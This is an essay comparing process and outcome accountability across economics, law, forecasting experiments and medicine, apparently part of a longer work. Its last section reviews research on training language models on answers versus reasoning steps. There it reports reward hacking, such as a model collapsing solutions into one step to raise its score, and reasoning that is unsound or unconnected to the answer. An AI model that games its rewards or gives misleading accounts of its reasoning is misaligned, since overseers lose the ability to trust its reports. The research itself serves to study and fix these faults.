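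His answer is the informativeness principle, which holds that a signal belongs in the evaluation if, and only if, it provides information about the worker's effort beyond what the result provides. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, but some of the machine's parts are outside the repairman's control. If the employer can tell which part failed, the repairman should earn more when it was a part he couldn't control than when it was one he serviced, even if the machine ran equally long.

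In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) uses insurance to show when a signal should not count. Good locks make a burglary less likely, but suppose they don't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then some evidence that the householder was careless, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. So the insurer should make the householder pay a fixed amount of any claim and cover the rest, however large.

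The controllability principle in accounting says that people's pay should depend only on what they can control. It resembles the Control Principle in ethics, and Holmström thinks it needs careful interpretation. A shop manager does not control sales at other shops, but if sales fell everywhere, the manager's own poor figures were probably due to the economy. To remove luck from the judgment, an evaluator therefore needs to look at things the manager could not control.

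By the same principle, working papers should count even when the client already knows that the report is correct. Even a very imperfect signal can help: Holmström shows that casual supervision can benefit both sides, and that an employer can save money by investigating only after bad results or at random. But his theorem assumes the signal is free and does not measure how much it is worth, so a client may reasonably decide that inspecting the papers costs too much. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the result to cases where a mathematical simplification in the original proof may fail.

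Measuring effort better can cause problems. Holmström warns that comparing colleagues with one another can discourage cooperation. Removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would filter out luck, but it would also distort their investment decisions, which should take oil prices into account.

The principle concerns incentives, not who deserves credit. In Holmström's model, the employer already knows that the worker will work hard, because the contract makes it worthwhile, so the employer learns nothing about effort from the result. The best contract still pays the worker as if the employer were inferring effort from the evidence, because paying this way gives the worker a reason to work hard.

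### What courts ask about conduct

Courts have to decide whether people who caused harm acted carelessly, usually long after everyone knows the outcome. *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (Brooke, 2015) describes how the judge in the 1957 English case of Bolam explained negligence to the jury. In an ordinary case, the standard is the reasonable conduct of "the man on the top of the Clapham omnibus", meaning an ordinary member of the public. Where the work takes special skill, the standard is the conduct of an ordinary competent practitioner.

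*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how such a standard deals with hindsight. In October 1947, two men had minor operations on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist had checked the ampoules for cracks, but British doctors did not learn of the danger of invisible cracks until a book described it in 1951.

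A strong dye in the phenol would have revealed the leak, and some hospitals already used one. The court still found that the anaesthetist had not been negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know of the risk. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." If competent anaesthetists had generally known of the risk, his own ignorance would not have excused him.

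The court also took the result into account. Under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an event that more likely than not came from negligence is itself evidence of negligence. Denning thought that two men paralysed after minor operations were entitled to an explanation. Once the hospital had given one, the rule no longer applied, and the court had only to decide whether the facts now known showed that anyone had been careless. The client should treat a wrong audit report in much the same way, as a reason to look at the working papers, and then judge the auditor mainly by what they contain.

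Luck still affects who has to pay damages. A careless doctor whose patient recovers anyway will usually owe nothing, while an equally careless colleague whose patient dies may owe a great deal. In negligence cases, courts judge conduct by what people should have known at the time, but they award compensation only for harm that happened.

Company directors get more protection when shareholders sue them over a decision that lost money. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) describes the business judgment rule, under which directors are not liable even if a judge thinks the decision was "stupid" or "egregious", as long as they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts consider how much time the directors had, what information they read,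 how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Courts usually step in only for gross negligence, and the rule may not protect a board if most of its members had a conflicting interest.

The Chancery court reasons mainly that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and so want each one to take some risks. Directors who might have to pay for losses themselves would choose safer projects. Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* reports that a Delaware judge used similar reasoning to clear Disney's directors in a dispute over the company's former president, Michael Ovitz. The judge said that courts should not discourage risk-taking by using "perfect hindsight".

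The difference between the two areas of law makes sense if results are evidence. Careful doctors hardly ever paralyse patients during minor operations, so when it happens, it is evidence of carelessness. A loss alone is much weaker evidence against a board, because careful boards often back projects that fail. But this doesn't fully explain the business judgment rule, which bars judges from treating a decision's content as a ground for liability even when the decision is egregious. An egregious decision is surely some evidence of a careless process, so by Holmström's principle the rule wastes information. The court defends the rule on the grounds that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that shareholders would lose more from timid directors than they would gain from the extra evidence.

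Judges may be unable to disregard hindsight even when instructed to. *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality* (Duh and Lin, 2010) reports an experiment with judges in Taiwan. Those who learned that the auditor's client had gone bankrupt rated the audit significantly lower, although the effect was weaker among more experienced judges. Investors usually sue auditors only after a company has failed, so judges in real cases nearly always know about the bankruptcy.

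A client's bankruptcy can be evidence of a poor audit when the audit file leaves gaps, so lower ratings after a bankruptcy are not necessarily biased. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, report evidence of both outcome bias and "reverse outcome bias", in which people give a bad outcome too little weight. Telling judges to ignore the bankruptcy completely might therefore make some of their verdicts less accurate.

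## Holding professionals to their methods or to their results

Courts judge conduct after something has gone wrong. Employers and regulators can also tell people in advance what they will be judged on, which may change how they work. An auditor who expects questions about the working papers will probably take more care over them than one who expects questions only about errors in the report.

People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a judgment or decision, whatever the result, while people under outcome accountability expect to be evaluated only on the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that most workplaces mix the two. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for results they cannot control. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that pressure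 for results makes people look for new ways to control those results, while rules about method give people an excuse when they fail.

### Having to explain a judgment

Most of the early experiments favoured process accountability. In two experiments reported in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996), participants judged other people's attitudes. Some expected to explain their procedure, and others expected to be evaluated on their accuracy. Those who had to explain their procedure gave better probability judgments, but the gain was narrow. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other, but did not improve overall accuracy. People are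 well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the things they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. They discriminate well if they give clearly higher probabilities to true things than to false ones.

Having to explain a judgment also has a drawback, because it seems to make people use more of the information they have, relevant or not. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked participants to make predictions from useful facts, sometimes mixed with useless ones. Participants who had to answer for their predictions responded more to additional useful facts, but useless facts also made their predictions less extreme.

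In another early experiment, by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people who answered for their decision process put less additional money into a failing project than people who answered for the results. However, Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, that a later attempt to replicate the finding failed.

### Phones and poisonous bugs

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether the advantage depends on the task. They ran three studies, one with 87 participants. In their phone task, participants played a marketing manager predicting the popularity of phones for elderly people from the phones' colour, size, shape and keyboard layout. After each prediction they saw the true figure, so they could learn. The process group expected to see one of the phones again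 and explain how they could tell its popularity, and they would be judged only on the quality of that explanation. The outcome group would be judged only on accuracy.

In the simple version of such a task, each feature adds a fixed amount, so red phones might always be two points more popular than blue ones. In the complex version, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so red might make a small phone more popular and a large one less popular. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments in simple tasks but gave no advantage in complex ones. De Langhe and colleagues explain this by how people solve each kind of task. In simple tasks, people can work out what each feature contributes, and they do this better if they expect to explain it. In complex tasks, they do better by comparing a new phone with ones they remember, and having to explain themselves doesn't improve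 their memory.

Sluga repeated the simple version with students from the same pool of volunteers. The process group again did better, but by about half as much, and the statistical evidence was much weaker.

Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit at all. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5, and the formula was:

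toxicity = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

The task is complex because the features multiply one another. Raising x₁ by one point adds about 0.5 to the toxicity if x₂ and x₃ are both 0, but about 6.4 if they are both 5. In the second experiment, 110 people in Basel did a simple version, in which toxicity was 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄.

Participants practised on 25 bugs, each shown ten times, and the process group had to justify 20 of their 250 estimates so that another person could reproduce them. In a later test without feedback, the typical error in the complex task was 6.2 points for the process group and 5.5 for the control group, which had not justified any estimates. In the simple task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical evidence favoured no effect of justification in the complex task and was against a benefit in the simple one. People became slightly less confident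 in an estimate when they had to justify it. Those who gave better justifications were not noticeably more accurate.

These results do not directly contradict those of de Langhe and colleagues, who compared process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability instructions. They suggest that the difference in the earlier study may have arisen because outcome accountability made people perform worse, not because process accountability made them perform better. But everyone in their experiment, including the control group, earned money for accurate estimates and so had some reason to care about outcomes, which complicates this explanation. Twenty justifications in 250 trials may also have been too few to change how people worked.

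### Ten months of forecasts

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested accountability over a much longer period. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 1,850 people spent ten months answering up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

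All the forecasters had 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both equally. Half of the process score depended on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well those reasons applied the training.

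The outcome score was the Brier score. For each option, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the option came true and 0 if it did not, and then adds up the squares. If someone gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 75 per cent chance, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
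|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Outcome and process equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On yes-or-no questions, the outcome group's lead over the process group was equivalent to always giving the right answer a 63 per cent chance instead of 59 per cent. The lead was larger on later questions in the tournament. When the researchers scored forecasters individually instead of averaging their forecasts, the outcome group's lead over the process group was small, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group.

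A comparison group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between this group and the main experiment, and they gave this group no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as trained ones.

The process group's comments changed more readers' minds, and in that sense its members shared knowledge better. When readers changed a forecast, they moved closer to the truth 85 per cent of the time. The average improvement was about the same whichever group the comment came from, so the process group's advice was more persuasive but no better.

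The process group's lower accuracy is surprising, since forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in all three groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that people can learn things from results that the guidelines leave out, and that those who answer only for process have little reason to look for them. The scoring may also have contributed. In earlier years, a forecaster who linked to many sources had probably read them, but someone who wants a higher process score can add links without reading much. The researchers made the score harder to inflate this way by not telling forecasters exactly which habits counted.

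### Why the experiments disagree

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability led to better performance in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, while outcome accountability led to better performance in complex tasks, by 0.48.

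This pattern fits the forecasting tournament, but the evidence that complexity explains the differences is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Only three of the nine experiments counted as simple, and results varied greatly within both categories. The classification is also debatable. The two raters gave the lowest possible complexity score to thinking up ideas for a new product. They gave their highest score to the phone task, although de Langhe and colleagues treat tasks in which each feature adds a fixed amount as relatively simple.

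It may matter more whether people know a good method and can describe it. An auditor who has to explain how they compared forty prices with forty deeds will notice if they skipped one. A valuer pricing an unusual building may rely on a memory of similar sales, and an explanation written afterwards may have little to do with how they reached the price.

Patil and colleagues argue that laboratory studies may make process accountability look better than it would be in a company with many rules. Participants in these studies usually don't know which methods the evaluator approves of, so they think through several possibilities to be safe. Employees often know exactly which procedure their managers want, and following it protects them if things go wrong, even if the procedure is poor.

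The experiments may also have treated the groups differently in other ways. Process groups often expected an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups were only offered a bonus. Patil and colleagues think the interview may have made participants feel respected, and that close monitoring by a distrustful manager would have the opposite effect. Their explanation is plausible, but few studies have tested it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability does harm by causing stress. According to Sluga, the only study known to have measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

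The timing of feedback also matters. Most of the laboratory experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. The forecasters held accountable for outcomes received scores about three times a month, and every question had a definite answer. In many professions, results arrive much later and are harder to interpret.

### Structure, process and outcome in medicine

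Doctors have argued for decades about whether to judge care by its methods or its results. Many use Donabedian's scheme, which divides what an evaluator can examine into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting of care, including equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is what doctors and nurses do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. For a heart attack, having a heart specialist on call is part of the structure, giving aspirin promptly is part of the process, and survival is an outcome.

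Structure is usually the easiest of the three to check, but a well-equipped hospital can still give poor care. Process measures are useful only if the steps they count improve health, and outcome measures only if better care could change the outcome. Donabedian warned that outcomes also depend on factors other than care, and *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists chance, how staff recorded the data and how ill the patients already were.

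*Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) examines how well process and outcome measures reveal poor treatment of heart attacks. It compares two fictional hospitals that differ in their use of proven treatments such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs. *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in the same issue, explains that death rates were insensitive to quite wide differences in care, even under ideal conditions.

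Some invented figures show why. Suppose 12 per cent of heart attack patients die without a certain drug and 9 per cent die with it. One hospital gives the drug to 90 per cent of its patients and another gives it to 60 per cent. Their death rates will be:

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 12% = 9.3%

0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 12% = 10.2%

A difference of 30 percentage points in treatment therefore produces a difference of only 0.9 points in deaths. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed from each hospital for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

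n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hospitals' rates. n is about 29 for the treatment rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and about 17,000 for the death rates of 0.093 and 0.102. If each hospital treats 400 heart attacks a year, an inspector could detect the difference from about a month of treatment records, but would need more than 40 years of death records. The calculation assumes that both hospitals' patients are equally ill. In practice they may not be, which makes death rates even harder to interpret.

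In *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) argue for judging clinical practice by process. Chance and differences between patients usually affect process scores less than they affect death rates.

### How much do process scores reveal about survival?

An inspector who can easily see that a hospital is missing a step still needs to know how much that step matters. In *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, an older review of the debate, McAuliffe concluded that outcome measures were not clearly better than process measures, but also that nobody had adequately tested whether process measures were valid.

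In *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) later compared process scores with death rates at 3,657 American hospitals. The scores covered ten steps in treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For heart attacks, the death rate within 30 days was 0.6 percentage points lower at hospitals at the 75th percentile of the process scores than at those at the 25th, and the death rate within a year was 1.2 points lower. For heart failure, the differences were only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

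The recommended treatments can still be useful despite these small differences. In the invented example, the drug prevented a quarter of deaths, yet two hospitals that used it very differently were only 0.9 points apart. Across thousands of patients, that difference amounts to many lives. But a patient who chooses a hospital by its process scores will learn little about their own chance of survival, which also depends on things the scores don't measure, such as how quickly nurses notice a complication.

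Process scores are especially limited for surgery, because a record can show that a surgeon completed every step of an operation but not how skilfully. A surgeon's results depend on that skill, so the case for looking at outcomes is stronger, provided there are enough operations to compare.

### Turning away the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. The patients selected for bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were avoiding sicker patients. Publication also seems to have helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But overall, costs rose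 and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

Officials try to prevent this by adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons may notice risks that aren't in the records. Suppose an average surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. On average, 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 patients will die. If the official adjustment puts the sicker patients' risk at only 5.5 per cent, it will predict 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9 deaths. The surgeon will appear to lose nearly 50 per cent more patients than expected.

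The surgeon can bring the published figure back to average by refusing the 20 sicker patients. But if each of them has a 20 per cent risk of dying without the operation, the refusals will cause two more deaths on average, and those deaths won't appear in the surgeon's record.

### Box-ticking and altered scores

People who are judged on process can game the records instead. Patil and colleagues describe the worry about "cosmetic compliance", such as school administrators pretending to use the best teaching methods while their students learn no more than before. A hospital that earns points for advising smokers to quit could hand every smoker a leaflet and tick the box. Worse, BF Borgers put new dates on old audit papers.

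Some people follow a procedure exactly but use it to protect themselves. A doctor may order a test because it is easy to defend later, even if it probably won't help the patient. Every record will be true, and an inspector who checks only whether the doctor followed the guidelines will find nothing wrong.

Managers often assume that outcomes are harder to fake than processes, so they favour outcome accountability for people they distrust. Patil and colleagues report that, in research by Philip Tetlock and others, American liberals were more likely to want strict outcome accountability for corporate managers responsible for equal opportunities in hiring, and conservatives were more likely to want it for public school teachers.

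The researchers then told participants that people had cheated under outcome accountability. In one version, teachers had altered test scores. Liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives saw further proof that teachers needed tougher outcome accountability. When the cheats were corporate managers who had manipulated figures on minority advancement, the two sides swapped positions, so their conclusions depended on whom they already trusted.

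### Combining the two

The forecasting tournament gives some reason to combine process and outcome accountability, since the hybrid group was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of the two, and suggest adjusting it to the task and to how reliably good methods lead to good results. Some financial firms combine them differently, by limiting the risks that investment staff may take and rewarding high returns within those limits.

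Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids can also combine the worst of both systems. People with two competing goals may neglect one of them, or put off decisions because they cannot satisfy both.

A hospital could reduce the conflict by using each kind of measure where it works best. It could check whether heart attack patients received proven drugs, and judge surgery by its results. It could also count deaths among everyone referred for an operation, including those the surgeons refused, so that surgeons could not improve the figures simply by turning away very sick patients whom the operation would probably have saved. The hospital would still need many years of data to tell a slightly worse surgeon from an unlucky one.

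## Training AI systems on final answers or on reasoning steps

Surgeons may turn away very sick patients to protect their reputations if officials publish their death rates. Training pushes a language model towards whatever earns a higher score, so developers also have to think about what their scores reward. They can score a model's final answers or the steps of its reasoning. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each step.

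### How the two methods work

In outcome supervision, developers collect problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, and a program compares the last line with the known answer. The program gives one point for a match and none otherwise, whatever the other lines contain.

Process supervision requires a label for every step. To get these labels, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed people a model's solution next to a correct one and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). The researchers labelled every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect.

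People cannot label every solution a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels. A reward model trained on final answers estimates the chance that a solution reaches the correct answer. One trained on steps estimates the chance that each step is correct. Multiplying the step estimates gives a score for the whole solution, the estimated chance that it contains no mistakes.

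Suppose a landlord owns five blocks of 12 flats and sells 20 of the flats. Asked how many are left, a model writes:

1. The landlord has 5 blocks with 12 flats in each.
2. 5 × 12 = 50.
3. 50 − 20 = 40.

The right answer is 60 − 20 = 40. This solution reaches it only because two errors cancel out, but a check of the final answer gives it full marks. A reward model that scores each step might rate the steps 0.95, 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to about 0.06. A solution with three steps each rated 0.95 would score about 0.86. However, multiplying penalises longer solutions, since 20 steps each rated 0.95 would score only about 0.36.

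Developers can use these scores to select solutions without changing the model. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

They can also use the scores for reinforcement learning, which changes the model. An answer check can do this without any reward model. In one common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

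advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If the landlord solution is among the right ones, training reinforces "5 × 12 = 50" as much as the answer.

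Most solutions containing an arithmetic mistake end with a wrong answer, so training on final answers still discourages such mistakes on average. It has much less effect on mistakes that rarely change the answer.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the methods on primary-school word problems. In the purest answer-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the correct answer. In the step-based version, the model first learned from human-written solutions. It then wrote 96 candidates for each step and learned from the one that a step-scoring reward model rated highest.

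The choice of training method made little difference to how many final answers were correct. Models that learned from answers alone got 23.5 per cent of the test problems wrong, against 22.3 per cent for models that imitated human solutions. When a reward model selected the final solution, the error rates fell to 16.6 and 14.8 per cent.

The reasoning differed more. People found mistakes in the reasoning behind 12.4 per cent of correct answers under the best training based only on answers, compared with 3.8 per cent under step-based training. One answer-trained model correctly worked out how many face masks a character uses in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

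These percentages are rough. The raters checked 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the figures fall to 2.1 and 0.5 per cent. If it counts when either rater found it, they rise to 22.8 and 7.1 per cent.

Step scores may also have contributed less than the comparison suggests. Another model first learned from human-written solutions and then trained on final answers alone. When a reward model trained on answers selected among its solutions, only 3.7 per cent of its correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Imitating good examples seems to have mattered at least as much as scoring each step.

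The reward model trained on final answers also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

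In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 labels on reasoning steps. The model generated 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one attempt per problem. The reward model trained on reasoning steps picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the one trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer solved 69.6 per cent.

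The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both. The large step-scoring model supplied the labels in place of people, and step-based training again did better. It also did better on recent science and mathematics exam questions, scoring 72.9 per cent against 63.8. Rating each solution by its worst step, instead of multiplying the scores of all its steps, hardly changed the main result.

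Developers sometimes have to give up performance to make a system safer, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics, because rewarding human-approved reasoning also gave better results.

Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that solved the problems, and they graded the selected solutions only by their final answers. Their experiment is good evidence that step feedback helps find better answers, but it does not test whether step feedback makes a model reason more soundly.

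### Why answer-based training became standard

Checking answers is cheaper than checking reasoning steps, because a program can do it for millions of solutions without human labels. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a set layout, without scoring the content of its reasoning. The model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its solutions became longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches.

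DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. It also avoided learned reward models for both answers and steps because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the work. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken a lot of resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts, adds that in general reasoning it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

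Reward hacking helps explain why step scores could work well for selecting solutions but badly for training. Lightman and colleagues' step-scoring model missed some errors, such as a count of five ways to swap two balls when there were ten. A missed error during selection can lead to the wrong choice for one problem, but during reinforcement learning it also makes similar errors more likely in later solutions.

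Cheng, Li and colleagues ran into this problem in a project called PURE. One set-up's scoring favoured solutions with fewer steps, and the model ended up writing each solution as a single, extremely long step, according to the project's training records, *Logs of PURE*. If training adds up the step scores, a model can also raise its total by padding a bad solution with obvious truths. The project's paper, *Stop Summation* (2025), argues for using the lowest step score instead, because padding cannot raise it.

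Before the hacking began, step rewards gave an average accuracy of 49.3 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.3 per cent for answer checks. Combining the two gave 53.3 per cent and kept training stable, even though the researchers used known answers for only 800 of the 8,000 problems. A small number of reliable answer checks was apparently enough to prevent the hacking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a different argument, that step rewards would have kept R1-Zero from learning to correct itself. This could happen under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, which counts every step after a mistake as incorrect. A solution that includes a mistake and then its correction would score badly. An answer check would give that solution full marks, which seems fairer. But the objection is to that rule, and developers could write one that gives credit for corrections.

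DeepSeek gave the reasoning some weight in training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, although this slightly reduced performance. Its reward model for safety scored both the reasoning and the answer.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of flawed reasoning that led a small model, Qwen3-4B, to correct answers after the researchers trained it on answers alone. The most common flaw was ignoring a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Some answers were correct by numerical coincidence, as when crossing out the sixes turns 16/64 into 1/4. In a "miracle step", the model writes some confused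 lines and then suddenly states the correct result.

To find out where these results came from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer 83 per cent of the time on problems where the model had produced a miracle step, and 63 per cent of the time on problems where its solution had other flaws. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. The model's answers included it at least 33 per cent of the time on each of four tests. The researchers think the model had memorised some answers in earlier training, but they call the evidence correlational.

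Leading models of 2025 had the same problem. The researchers gave them 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. They found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. The rates on ordinary questions are probably lower, because the researchers picked questions that tend to produce such reasoning.

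To fix this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a reward model to score whole solutions against it. Rewarding the small model for these scores instead of for correct final answers cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. The share with at least one correct answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, rose from about 58 to 84 per cent.

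Both answers and reasoning therefore improved, but a much stronger model wrote the marking schemes, which may explain some of the gain. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

Chess allows a stricter test, because a program can check many of the claims a player might make about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught two language models to imitate 10,000 written analyses. Each analysis compared three possible moves and gave the player's chance of winning after each one. The researchers then trained one version of each model only on the quality of its chosen move, and another on both the move and whether its statements agreed with the rules and with Stockfish, a strong chess program.

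| Model and training | Found the best move | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest | Average error in stated winning chances (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, then moves only | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.45 |
| Qwen, then moves and statements | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.22 |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama, then moves only | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.73 |
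| Llama, then moves and statements | 54.5% | 98.5% | 0.29 |

Training on moves alone made both models much better at chess and much worse at explaining their moves. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70 per cent of positions. Checking the statements fixed the explanations, which is unsurprising because training then rewarded the statements directly. The more useful finding is that the quality of the moves stayed almost unchanged.

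Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on primary-school word problems with a smaller model. After imitation and then training on answers alone, the model solved 76.0 per cent of the problems, but its final answer matched its reasoning 62 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent after imitation. With step checks, it solved 76.3 per cent, and its final answer matched its reasoning 89 per cent of the time. The arithmetic within the steps improved slightly after answer-only training.

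A written step can also be correct without affecting the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and making it answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its eventual answer after the first line as after the last, the later lines made no difference. They call the size of the reasoning's effect on the answer causal importance. They also measured sufficiency, which is high if a second model gives the same answer whether it sees the reasoning alone or with the question.

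Researchers trained a small Qwen model on answers alone in 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell in 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell in 17. Answer-only training therefore does not consistently make reasoning either more or less informative. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, or slightly better. On the other puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. In many cases, then, the reasoning did not matter because the model could solve the puzzle without it. This does no harm to someone who only wants the answer, but the reasoning could mislead someone who reads it to learn how the model got there, much as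 an audit file assembled after the auditor signed the report could mislead an inspector.

Yu and colleagues could fix this without reducing accuracy. Adding a reward for causal importance or for sufficiency generally raised both measures. On eight puzzles where both were close to zero, they first had the model imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model. Sufficiency then reached about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the end of training, instead of staying below 0.1, and accuracy was also higher.

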